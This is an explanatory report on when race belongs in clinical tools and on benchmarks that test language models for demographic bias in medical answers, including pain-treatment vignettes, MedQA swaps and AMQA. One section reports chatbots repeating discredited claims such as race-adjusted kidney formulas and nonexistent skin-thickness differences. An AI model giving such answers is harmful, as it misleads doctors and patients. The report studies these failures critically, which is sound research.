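| Judging the risk of skin cancer | Pigmentation and its protection against sunlight | Skin type, past sunburn and number of moles |
| Ordering a gene test before carbamazepine | A variant of the HLA-B gene | The gene test |
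| Interpreting a pulse oximeter | Pigmentation | Skin tone, or the oxygen level in a sample of arterial blood |

Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, is the clearest case for using ancestry. In rare cases it causes a sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. The risk is much higher in people with the genetic variant HLA-B\*15:02. Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advised doctors, before prescribing the drug, to test patients whose ancestry makes the variant more likely. "Asian" is too broad a category, because more than 15% of people in some parts of Southeast Asia carry the variant, compared with fewer than 1% in Japan and Korea.

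Chen and colleagues (2011) tried this approach with 4,877 patients in Taiwan. They gave other treatment to the 7.7% who carried the variant. None of the remaining patients developed the reaction, although past rates would have predicted about ten cases. At those rates, only about 3 in 100 carriers would have had the reaction. If a vignette asks for the next step before carbamazepine, the right answer can be a gene test for a patient of Thai descent and a prescription for a patient of Irish descent. If the vignette already reports a negative test, the right answer is the same for both.

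Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through it, tend to read too high on dark skin. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) studied hospital patients with reassuring readings of 92 to 96%. Arterial blood samples showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88%, in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. If a model recommends an arterial sample for a breathless Black patient with a reading of 93%, but not for a White patient with the same reading, the difference may therefore be a reasonable allowance for the device's error. Skin tone would be a better guide than race, because people recorded as Black vary widely in pigmentation.

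Fayyaz and colleagues cite oximetry as a justified difference that a bias test should allow. They also write that race may justify different treatment for skin cancer but not for kidney disease. The claim about kidney disease would have contradicted recommended US practice before 2021. Whether the claim about skin cancer holds depends on the clinical question. Melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, is more than 20 times as common in White Americans as in Black Americans, so advice about sun protection and routine skin checks can reasonably differ.

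However, sunlight plays little part in causing melanomas on the palms and soles and under the nails, and dark skin gives little protection against them. A patient of any race needs a biopsy if a dark streak under one nail is widening and spreading onto the surrounding skin. If a model reassured a Black patient with these signs because melanoma is rare in Black people, it could delay the diagnosis of a cancer that doctors already tend to find later in Black patients.

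### The case for keeping race in some tools

Defenders of the kidney adjustment can point to validation data in which removing race from the creatinine equation more than doubled the gap in errors between groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that Hsu and colleagues also found equations without race less accurate, even after allowing for other influences on creatinine. An estimate that is too low can also harm a patient, because doctors may reduce the dose of a cancer drug, withhold a diabetes drug or turn down a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney.

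The main reply is that a second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, works better than race. Most cells produce cystatin C, so its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. In the validation data, the 2021 equation that uses both substances came within 30% of the measured GFR for about 91% of people in both groups. However, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, cystatin C tests are relatively expensive and not widely available. Obesity, inflammation and steroid drugs can also distort the result.

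Creatinine estimates are also imprecise for individuals. If an eGFR of 59 is within 30% of the true value, the true value could be anywhere from about 45 to 84, and more than one estimate in ten is further off than that. For the man with a creatinine of 1.4, the difference between 59 and 65 matters less than this uncertainty. A doctor making an important decision near a cutoff should order the second test instead of debating the adjustment. The adjustment matters more for a whole population, because it moves everyone in the group in the same direction.

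Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) make a different argument for keeping race, based on the quality of medical data. In their study, a family history of bowel cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants, possibly because their relatives had poorer access to diagnosis. A record showing no family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient, and a formula that includes race can allow for this. Better records would remove the need for the adjustment, but a doctor can't recover a diagnosis that a patient's grandparent never received. The reason for using race is much better here than in the carbamazepine example, where a single test for the gene variant makes ancestry unnecessary.

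### Discredited claims in the answers of language models

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, a group of physicians (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four commercial chatbots repeated outdated or false claims about race. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions five times each, clearing the conversation each time, which gave 45 answers per model. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims, and a third settled disagreements.

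All four models gave at least some such answers. When the researchers asked how to calculate eGFR, without mentioning race, both OpenAI models sometimes used the race adjustment and justified it with the claim about muscle mass. The models mentioned race in answers about lung capacity only when the question included it. One GPT-4 answer put normal values 10 to 15% lower for Black people. All four models also described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and White people.

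GPT-4 correctly answered in all five runs that pain threshold does not differ by race, while Claude sometimes answered that there is a biological difference. Every model rejected the claim that White people have larger brains. Some wrong answers appeared in only a few of the five runs, so a researcher who asked each question once could have missed them.

Unlike the false claims about skin and pain, the outdated formulas were once standard. The two OpenAI models had learned mostly from text written before September 2021, when the kidney task force published its final recommendation, so most of what they had learned about eGFR was correct when it was written. The thoracic society issued its advice on lung function in the same year the models were tested. This timing helps explain the errors, though a patient would still receive the wrong estimate. In one later study, human raters also overlooked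 an outdated kidney formula in a model's answer.

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related question with seven newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Thinking. They described two healthy ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. They then gave both children the same risk factor, such as poor sleep, and asked again. They also asked some general questions about a single child, for a total of 78 prompts, and ran each prompt three times on every model.

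Most of the models named the Black or Hispanic child over the White child on most topics. They named the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. None of the answers to the general questions contained stigmatising language.

These answers are hard to call discredited claims because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. But the researchers told the models that all other conditions were equal. If that includes family income, diet and neighbourhood, much of the reason for the group difference is gone, and "about the same" is probably the best answer. If it covers only the children's health, the higher base rate still applies. Asking "which child" also encourages a model to choose one. The results suggest that newer models still readily treat race as a risk factor, but they do not show whether those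 models would use the old kidney equation or claim that Black patients have thicker skin.

### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital or other covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. This includes paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

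The rule prohibits discrimination through the use of these tools, but it does not ban race or sex as inputs. Since 1 May 2025, organisations have also had two continuing duties. They must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

The 2021 kidney equation falls under the rule because it uses age and sex, although removing either would make it less accurate. A hospital that still used the 2009 equation would find that much harder to justify. A chatbot that a hospital uses for clinical advice is also a decision support tool, but ChatGPT is not when a patient uses it at home. The rule is less clear about whether race counts as an "input variable" when a doctor types it into a question to a chatbot.

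In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. It left the provision on decision tools in place, and an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the rest of the rule remained in force.

In July 2026, HHS also ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

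LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the change as limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal Section 1557's duties for decision tools. It may still weaken those duties, because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 itself covers disparate impact. In October 2026, KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* was still discussing the potential consequences for racial health disparities.

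The change probably matters most for tools that do not use race but still give worse results for one group. A formula with a race term treats patients differently by design, so a complaint about it would not need to rely on disparate impact. It is unclear whether HHS would pursue such a complaint. Shortly before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that changed priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance had made HHS's enforcement plans unclear.

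## Experts certify pain vignettes and 100 exam questions as neutral

A test builder can try to avoid disputes like those over kidney equations and prostate screening by using only cases in which the patient's demographics clearly do not matter. Someone still has to decide which cases qualify, and two early tests left this to people with medical training. A clinician wrote new cases about pain relief for one test, and two experts approved existing exam questions for the other.

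### Pain cases in which every patient needs treatment

Pain is an obvious place to look for bias because no test measures it objectively, so doctors rely heavily on what the patient tells them. *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of US emergency departments in which Black patients were almost 40% less likely than White patients to receive any painkiller. Its 55 vignettes test whether language models have learned this pattern.

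In a typical vignette, a 62-year-old patient who has had lung cancer develops sudden back pain while cooking breakfast. Ibuprofen and paracetamol have not helped, and an MRI shows a fractured vertebra and cancer that has spread. The model must decide whether to offer an injection of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and whether the dose should be low or high. Other vignettes cover long-term pain, pain without cancer and pain after surgery.

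A clinician with four years of medical experience designed 50 of the vignettes so that the patient should receive the drug regardless of race or sex, and either dose would be acceptable. Any refusal is therefore a mistake, and if a model refuses one group more often, that group is clearly worse off. The other five vignettes, where the right answer is no, serve only as worked examples for the model. Logé and colleagues found these harder to write because no objective measure can show that a patient does not need pain relief. The case would have to be trivial, such as a scraped knee, or involve complications such as a history of drug abuse.

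Each vignette has blanks for the patient's name, race, sex and pronouns. The researchers filled these in for men and women described as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, which gave 400 prompts. They took ten names per group, such as Darnell for Black men and Megan for White women, from a data set that records how common each first name is in each racial group.

The neutrality of these cases depends on the clinician's design. Two other doctors reviewed a random selection of the cases and approved them all. But the researchers asked them only whether the scenario was credible, the clinical information coherent and the detail sufficient for a decision, not whether the right answer would be the same for every patient.

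It surely would be for the patient with the fractured vertebra. Long-term pain is less straightforward. One vignette, which also appears in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024), describes a 52-year-old who has had back and leg pain for several years and is considering surgery. The question is whether to offer hydrocodone, another opioid. In 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, so some doctors might refuse it. They would presumably refuse men and women of every race, so the case can be demographics-independent even if the answer key is wrong. But if refusing is defensible, a model that refuses one group more often is not necessarily treating that group worse.

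Logé and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate ChatGPT. Across the eight groups, GPT-3's average probability of refusing treatment was lowest for White men, at 24.8%, and highest for Black women, at 26.6%. Of 28 comparisons between groups, 13 were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the probability of refusal never exceeded 37% for any patient, and the researchers had set GPT-3 to give its most likely answer, so it would have treated all 400 patients, with no answer flips.

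The experiment also had no control for noise. Logé and colleagues suggest adding one in future work by describing the patient with an irrelevant word such as "green" or "short". Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, repeated the experiment and added meaningless edits. They found five statistically significant differences between demographic groups, and in four of these cases a meaningless edit also had a significant effect. Much of what looked like racial bias may therefore have been sensitivity to wording.

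### Newer models on the same pain cases

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 more recent models in November 2026, most of them from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They ran some models with several settings, such as reasoning on or off, making 24 configurations. All 24 answered six new vignettes about acute pain, and 17 of them also answered Q-Pain's 50.

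Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to prescribe an opioid. One version of each prompt stated the patient's race and sex, and another only implied them through a name, plus pronouns in the Q-Pain cases. Young and Matthews compared each group with a White man in the same case. They also ran every prompt several times to measure how often a model changed its answer.

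None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. The table covers the 238 comparisons per outcome that used the Q-Pain cases. Its last column counts those whose 90% interval for the difference stayed within the stated margin.

| Outcome | Largest difference from a White man | Comparisons within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 0.17 points | 237 of 238 within 0.25 points |
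| Opioid offered | 10.3 percentage points | 229 of 238 within 10 percentage points |
| High dose recommended | 9.7 percentage points | 222 of 238 within 10 percentage points |

The evidence is strong for pain ratings and weaker for prescriptions. A model that offered opioids to Black patients 5 percentage points less often could have gone undetected in many of these comparisons, and that gap would matter in a busy hospital. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied to each configuration separately, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

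Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. The share of responses recommending the high dose for the White man ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the configuration.

Some of the agreement between groups probably reflects how clear the cases are. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which leaves few uncertain decisions that bias could change. Every Q-Pain case in the audit calls for treatment, so a model that offered opioids to everybody would pass, as would one that gave White patients opioids they did not need. The result may not extend to other tasks. *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage by the same two researchers, found that changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model.

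Young and Matthews drafted the six new vignettes with a language model, and no clinician reviewed them. One concerns a patient in a sickle cell crisis. Sickle cell disease is much more common in Black Americans, but the vignette includes the diagnosis, so race adds nothing to it. Leaving the case out did not change the conclusions of their first study, which covered four models.

In the researchers' pilot, the vignettes stated the patient's pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. A copied rating could not show bias, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from the vignettes. They also used two names for each group in the new vignettes. Google's Gemma 3 model gave Greg Baker an average rating of 7.67, while the other 15 names received between 7.73 and 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the model would have seemed to rate White men's pain lower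 than everyone else's. The original Q-Pain experiment used only one name per group in each vignette, so an unusual response to one name could have affected the result in any single case.

### One hundred questions from a medical exam

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023) decided against using pain cases in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* because, they argue, unbiased data are hard to obtain in a field with such extreme societal bias. This objection would be decisive if the answer key came from real prescriptions, since the key would then contain the bias the test is meant to find. It applies less to Q-Pain, whose clinician invented the patients and prescribed treatment for all of them. Exam questions may also be biased, because their writers choose which patients to describe as Black, gay or poor.

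Shaier and colleagues chose 100 questions from MedQA, looking for ones whose answers do not depend on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They give pregnancy and prostate cancer as examples of topics to avoid. Two medical experts verified that the answers to the chosen questions did not depend on demographics.

A program then replaced every word that revealed the patient's gender, including "he", "she", "wife" and "boyfriend", with a placeholder. In one question, a 23-year-old woman who sees a psychiatrist about anxiety became a "patient" and "they". The researchers used this neutral version to make others in which the patient was female, Black, bisexual, an Asian male or a Hispanic female named Guadalupe. The combinations of sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation and name they used produced 167 versions of each question, or 16,700 in all.

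The researchers tested two small systems from 2021 and 2022. BioLinkBERT learned from the abstracts of medical papers and the citations between them. QAGNN combines a language model with a knowledge graph, a network of about 10,000 medical concepts and the links between them. It finds the medical terms in a question, retrieves the part of the graph that connects them, and uses this together with the question's text to score each answer option. The researchers expected QAGNN to be less sensitive to demographics because its graph contains none, but a patient's ethnicity can still influence the answer through the question's text.

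Adding demographic details changed up to 15% of QAGNN's answers and up to 23% of BioLinkBERT's. The 23% was for patients described as homosexual and female. To check how much a trivial wording change would affect the answers, the researchers replaced "patient" with "person" in the first sentence of the neutral version, which changed 2% of each system's answers.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Both systems answered about 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 comparison scored almost 95% on MedQA. A small edit can easily change the answers of a system with accuracy this low. Shaier and colleagues also tested a version of BioLinkBERT trained on general English instead of medical text. It scored only 26% on the original questions, and adding the patient's sex changed up to 17% of its answers, compared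 with 6% for the medical version.

### Why accuracy hides changed answers

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right, and a change from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the score. The table shows this for some of the descriptions, each compared with the neutral version, on which both systems scored 40%.

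| System and added description | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Total changed | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT, female | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| QAGNN, female | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 40% |
| QAGNN, male | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 42% |
| QAGNN, White | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 36% |
| BioLinkBERT, Asian | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 36% |
| QAGNN, homosexual | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 37% |

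Measured by accuracy alone, adding "female" had no effect on either system. For the homosexual female patients, BioLinkBERT's accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points, even though 23 answers changed. Switching from one wrong answer to another matters more in a clinic than in an exam, because one wrong diagnosis can be much more dangerous than another.

Flip counts also don't show whether the added words helped or harmed, so readers need the accuracy figures too. QAGNN changed six answers for male patients and six for White patients, but its accuracy rose for the male patients and fell for the White patients.

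### How many of the changes were noise

With only 100 questions, the percentages are imprecise. If a fraction p of n answers changed, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Answers changed out of 100 | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either system, "patient" changed to "person" | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 6 | BioLinkBERT, patient described as female | 2.8% to 12.5% |
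| 23 | BioLinkBERT, patient described as homosexual and female | 15.8% to 32.2% |

The first two intervals overlap a lot. All the versions use the same 100 questions, so a more precise comparison (McNemar's test) counts the questions that changed under one edit but not the other. If both questions that changed with "person" also changed with "female", then four changed only with "female" and none only with "person", and the chance of a split at least this uneven is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. If no question changed with both edits, the split is 6 to 2 and the chance is 29%. Either way, the data do not show that BioLinkBERT was more sensitive to the patient's sex than to a meaningless edit.

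By contrast, the probability of getting 23 changes by chance is below 1 in 10,000, whatever the overlap. That is low enough to be convincing even though 23 was the largest of 52 such counts in the study. Something about those words clearly affected BioLinkBERT more than "person" did.

The changed answers need not reflect prejudice. Changing "patient" to "person" alters one word, whereas describing a homosexual female adds a term and changes every pronoun. Longer edits tend to change more answers, so Yang and colleagues compare each demographic edit with a paraphrase that alters roughly the same share of words. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. By that standard, 2% is probably too low an estimate of the noise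 in Shaier and colleagues' experiment.

The study's own results suggest a better baseline. BioLinkBERT changed 6 answers when the patient became White and 6 when the patient became heterosexual, and few people would suspect bias against either group. Perhaps adding any description changes about 6 answers. Names had a similar effect. QAGNN changed 10.5% of its answers for White, Black and Asian names alike, and 12.6% for Hispanic names, so nearly all of the effect seems to come from adding any name.

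The neutral version also contained clumsy grammar. In the anxiety example, "they" started a new job "and is very stressed". The male and female versions read normally, so specifying the patient's sex also corrected the grammar, which may account for some of the flips.

Modern chatbots add another kind of noise because they can give different answers to identical text. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 vignettes ten times each on one Claude model without changing anything. The model's decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

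They also show that a flip rate can miss a real bias. Suppose a model admits a man to hospital with probability p₀ and a woman with the same findings with probability p₁. The chance that its two answers differ is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = average noise rate + (p₁ − p₀)²

where the noise rate is the chance that two answers about the same patient differ, 2p(1 − p). If the model admits 50% of men and 60% of women, the noise rates are 50% and 48%, an average of 49%. The flip rate between men and women is 50%. A bias of 10 percentage points has added only one point to the flip rate, which a test of ordinary size would never detect.

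The remedy is to record the direction of the changes as well as their number. This is easy in Q-Pain, where refusing treatment is always the worse answer. MedQA's options have no such order, but a researcher can still check whether more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For QAGNN and White patients, four answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Four questions are too few to show a real effect, since a split that uneven would arise by chance one time in eight.

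### What two experts' approval can establish

All of these comparisons assume that the 100 questions are demographics-independent. Shaier and colleagues repeatedly say they are, and conclude that any change in an answer is a problem. Yet they give no written criteria for the experts' decisions, and they do not report how often the experts agreed or how many questions they rejected. They do not name the experts either, although they thank one doctor for help reviewing the data. One author worked for a hospital group, so the other expert may have belonged to the research team. Bellibatlu and colleagues are stricter. They require a reviewer from outside the team, and when a geriatrician checked four of their draft answer ranges, they did not count the two outside her specialty.

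The lack of written criteria matters because "does not depend on demographics" could describe either the disease or the answer. Shaier and colleagues introduce pregnancy and prostate cancer as conditions that are more common in some populations, which suggests a rule about diseases, but their stated aim is a rule about answers. For example, an expert who applied the rule to diseases would reject a question about the molecular defect in sickle cell disease because the disease is much more common in some groups, but an expert who applied it to answers would accept the question because the defect is the same in every patient.

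An agreement figure would help only if it allowed for chance. If each expert approved 90% of questions without reading them, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With a chance agreement of 82%, an impressive-sounding 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

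A rough calculation with invented rates shows how many unsuitable questions the experts could have missed. Suppose that 15% of the candidate questions had answers that depended on demographics, and that each expert overlooked a third of these. If the experts' oversights were independent, both would miss one in nine of these questions, and about 2 of the final 100 would be unsuitable. If they always overlooked the same ones, perhaps because they had similar training, 5 or 6 would be unsuitable. Five unsuitable questions could account for most of the 6 flips that BioLinkBERT made for female patients, but not for 23 flips.

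The systems' accuracy is a weak check on the experts' judgment. If a question depended on the patient's sex, removing that detail should have made the question harder. BioLinkBERT scored 39% on the original 100 questions and 40% on the neutral versions, while QAGNN scored 40% on both. We would expect similar scores if sex was irrelevant, but systems that got about 60% of the questions wrong may not have been using that detail anyway.

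The most obvious exceptions, such as labour and prostate biopsies, are presumably not in the set. Many questions are also easy to certify as neutral because the exam tests basic science. In one example from MedQA, an unconscious 18-year-old man smells of alcohol, and the candidate must choose the chemical reaction that alcohol favours in his liver cells. The answer would be the same for any patient. Questions that ask for a diagnosis or the next step in care are more doubtful, because two experts could easily disagree about whether they are neutral. Because Shaier and colleagues released their data, other doctors could review the 100 questions and publish how often they agree. Later researchers have tried screening with language models and with larger panels of raters.

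### When masking removes information the doctor needs

Shaier and colleagues masked gendered words to build their test, but they also discuss masking as a way to make a medical system fairer. This resembles the blindness method that Garg and colleagues described for toxic comments. A program removes the words before the question reaches the system, which takes little effort and no retraining. But Shaier and colleagues warn that some of these words are medically significant, so simple masking might reduce bias but make the answers worse.

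Their experiment could not measure that drawback, because the experts had chosen questions in which the demographic words should not matter. The drawback would appear in questions like those the experts left out, where the right answer depends on the patient's sex, such as the next step for the 25-year-old with abdominal pain or the meaning of a haemoglobin of 12.5.

Masking may not fully hide the patient's group either. A note can still mention a hysterectomy, a skin condition or a language barrier, and Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which race remained detectable in medical notes after redaction. A system could therefore still treat groups differently. A test that swaps only the explicit words would not detect this, because masking deletes those words from both versions.

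Shaier and colleagues propose that future methods mask demographic words only where they are not needed. Such a method would have to judge relevance for every new patient, which is harder than approving 100 exam questions in advance. A doctor's question may leave out the details that make the patient's sex relevant, and they may emerge only later in the conversation. If the method has already masked "woman" by then, the system will lack the information it needs to ask about pregnancy.

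## The same exam questions screened by language models

Two experts can check 100 exam questions by hand, but a larger benchmark needs a less laborious way to filter questions for relevance. Two research teams gave most of this work to a language model. Both started with the 1,273 questions in the US test set of MedQA, but their filters disagreed about at least 130 of them. The finished benchmarks also give opposite impressions of how biased the leading models are.

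### How each team filtered the questions

In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about whether changing the patient's sex or ethnicity would affect the clinical outcome. GPT-4's screening removed 602 questions from the sex set and 608 from the ethnicity set, leaving 671 and 665. The researchers cut these to 540 and 567 by hand, partly by dropping questions that already mentioned ethnicity. They then used the same filter to add 501 questions from MedQA's training data to each set. Their team included no medical professionals, and they warn that some questions specific to one group may remain.

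GPT-4 probably made the opposite mistake more often, treating ethnicity as relevant when it wasn't. It labeled ethnicity as affecting the answer to 608 questions, nearly half of those in a medical licensing exam. Exam writers usually leave ethnicity out and expect candidates to find the one correct answer without it. Ethnicity would matter in such a question only if adding it changed the correct answer, which seems unlikely for so many questions.

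In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used written rules and GPT-4o to remove questions that had no patient, needed an image, or had an answer that might depend on the patient's demographics. They wrote six versions of each of the remaining 801 questions, with a patient who was White, Black, male, female, high-income or low-income, for a total of 4,806.

Four reviewers checked these versions, two with experience in AI development and two with more than five years of medical training. They looked for changes to the clinical facts, hints at the answer and clumsy wording, and edited fewer than 100 versions. Since 801 × 6 is 4,806, they apparently did not discard any question that the filter had accepted. The benchmark is now called FairMedQA, and the *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark* still contains 801 questions.

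### At least 130 disputed questions

AMQA's filter could reject a question on more grounds than DiversityMedQA's, but it rejected only 472, compared with DiversityMedQA's 602 for sex alone. In DiversityMedQA, GPT-4 accepted 671 questions for sex, so at least 130 of AMQA's 801 questions must be ones that GPT-4 had rejected as dependent on sex. The same subtraction gives at least 136 for ethnicity.

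These are minimums, because every question that DiversityMedQA accepted and AMQA rejected adds one to the total. One of DiversityMedQA's sample questions refers to a photograph of the patient's face, which AMQA's rules exclude. If the two filters' choices were unrelated, the total for sex would be 801 × 602/1,273, or about 379. The true number therefore probably lies between 130, which is 16% of AMQA's questions, and 379.

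GPT-4 may have rejected some questions simply because they described no patient. That would not explain the 130, since AMQA removed such questions too.

The count does not show which filter was wrong, but one of the published examples illustrates how a filter could make a mistake. Both benchmarks use a question about a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who has ringing in his ears a week after starting chemotherapy. The candidate must choose how the drug attacks the tumour. The symptoms point to cisplatin, which works by cross-linking DNA. A filter based on a list of diseases might have wrongly rejected this question because bladder cancer is several times more common in men. The vignette already states the diagnosis, however, and cisplatin works the same way in everyone.

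A DiversityMedQA pair about a 68-year-old with pain in the right flank is less clear. An ultrasound shows a swollen right ureter, the tube that drains the kidney, and the task is to identify the underlying cause. In an older man, a doctor would consider an enlarged prostate, although that usually affects both sides. If enlarged prostate is one of the wrong options, the correct answer may be the same for a woman, but the question is easier because anyone can rule that option out. A filter that checks only whether the answer changes will miss this, and a model could score slightly higher on the questions about women without being biased.

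### What plain swaps found

Rawat and colleagues edited the questions by swapping the words that indicated the patient's sex or by adding one sentence at the start, such as "The patient is of African descent." They asked five models each question five times. No model's accuracy differed significantly between male and female patients.

The clearest ethnic difference was in Llama3-8B, a small model whose accuracy fell from 36.3% on the original questions to 30.5% for patients of African descent. Accuracy also fell for Caucasian patients, to 33.1%, so the extra sentence probably caused part of the loss. The significance test for these figures treats five answers to the same question as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When the researchers compared majority votes, which count each question once, the drops for African and Asian patients remained significant, but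 the drop for Caucasian patients did not.

These comparisons of accuracy hide many changed answers, as in the 100-question test. Rawat and colleagues report a ratio r, which is the number of questions a model got wrong in both versions divided by the number it got wrong in at least one. If w₁ and w₂ are the shares of wrong answers in the two versions, the share of questions that the model got right in only one version is

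(w₁ + w₂)(1 − r) / (1 + r)

GPT-3.5 got 39.0% of the original questions wrong and 39.2% of the versions with the patient's sex swapped, and the two sets of results had a correlation (r) of 0.60. About 20% of its answers therefore changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, though its accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. About 6% of GPT-4o's answers changed. Much of this may be noise. The five repeats could have shown how much, but the researchers did not use them for that.

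Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, made similar swaps in harder cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They used written rules to remove cases about sex-specific conditions, such as pregnancy and women's health, and every case that already stated the patient's ethnicity. The second rule is a crude but useful filter, because doctors often mention ethnicity when they consider it a clue.

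GPT-4o was 1.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and 4.2 points more accurate for White patients than for Black patients. The study's differences between ethnic groups are all multiples of about 0.46 points, which suggests around 216 cases per group. The 4.2-point gap would then be a net difference of nine cases. If at least 19 answers were right for one group and wrong for the other, chance alone would produce a net difference that large more than one time in 20.

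Ahmed and Sadka, in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, also found no significant differences when they tested Mistral 7B, another small model, on MedQA questions with the patient's sex, race or age changed. They selected cases that described an identifiable patient, which would not by itself exclude pregnant patients. In a manual check, they found that more than 95% of the altered questions kept their meaning and correct answer, so up to about 230 of the 4,659 could still be faulty.

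### Why AMQA found much larger gaps

AMQA's edits add a three-sentence background for each patient rather than just changing a word. GPT-4.1 wrote the backgrounds with access to the correct answer, under instructions to make the tested model more likely to choose either the right answer or a wrong one without changing the medical facts. For a misleading background, it was to "subtly suggest an alternative diagnosis" whenever possible. The White, male and high-income patients appear to have received the helpful backgrounds, and the Black, female and low-income patients the misleading ones.

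Another model worked the background into the vignette, and GPT-4o mini then answered the question. If its answer was the same as for a neutral version, GPT-4.1 received feedback and could rewrite the background up to twice. About 30% of the versions with Black patients changed GPT-4o mini's answer, more than half of them only after a rewrite. Xiao and colleagues chose a mid-strength model to answer the questions so that enough versions would change its answer. The benchmark also includes the versions that did not.

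The resulting gaps were large for all five main models. GPT-4.1 had the smallest, at 14.9 percentage points for race, 10.9 for sex and 13.2 for income. Qwen-Max had the largest, at 29.1, 28.1 and 24.7.

All three tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast. In the table, a positive number means higher accuracy for men or for White patients.

| Test | Edit | GPT-4o: men minus women | GPT-4o: White minus Black | GPT-4 Turbo: men minus women | GPT-4 Turbo: White minus Black |
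|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Words swapped, or one sentence added | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Benkirane and colleagues | Sex or ethnicity changed | −1.5 | +4.2 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Helpful or misleading background added | +14.1 | +18.7 | +16.9 | +20.1 |

The plain swaps produced small gaps in both directions. Xiao and colleagues consider such swaps too weak to reveal deeper bias and present AMQA's larger gaps as an advantage. Those larger gaps make AMQA a better test only if demographics caused them.

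AMQA's gaps are too lopsided to be noise. GPT-4.1 answered 16.2% of the questions correctly only for the White patient. Subtracting the overall gap of 14.9 points leaves 1.3% that it answered correctly only for the Black patient. But we would also expect this result if the backgrounds worked as intended, because GPT-4.1 had been told to make them helpful for the White patients and misleading for the Black patients. AMQA lacks a control that swaps the backgrounds between the two groups. If the gap reversed after the swap, the backgrounds would be responsible, and if it stayed the same, race would be.

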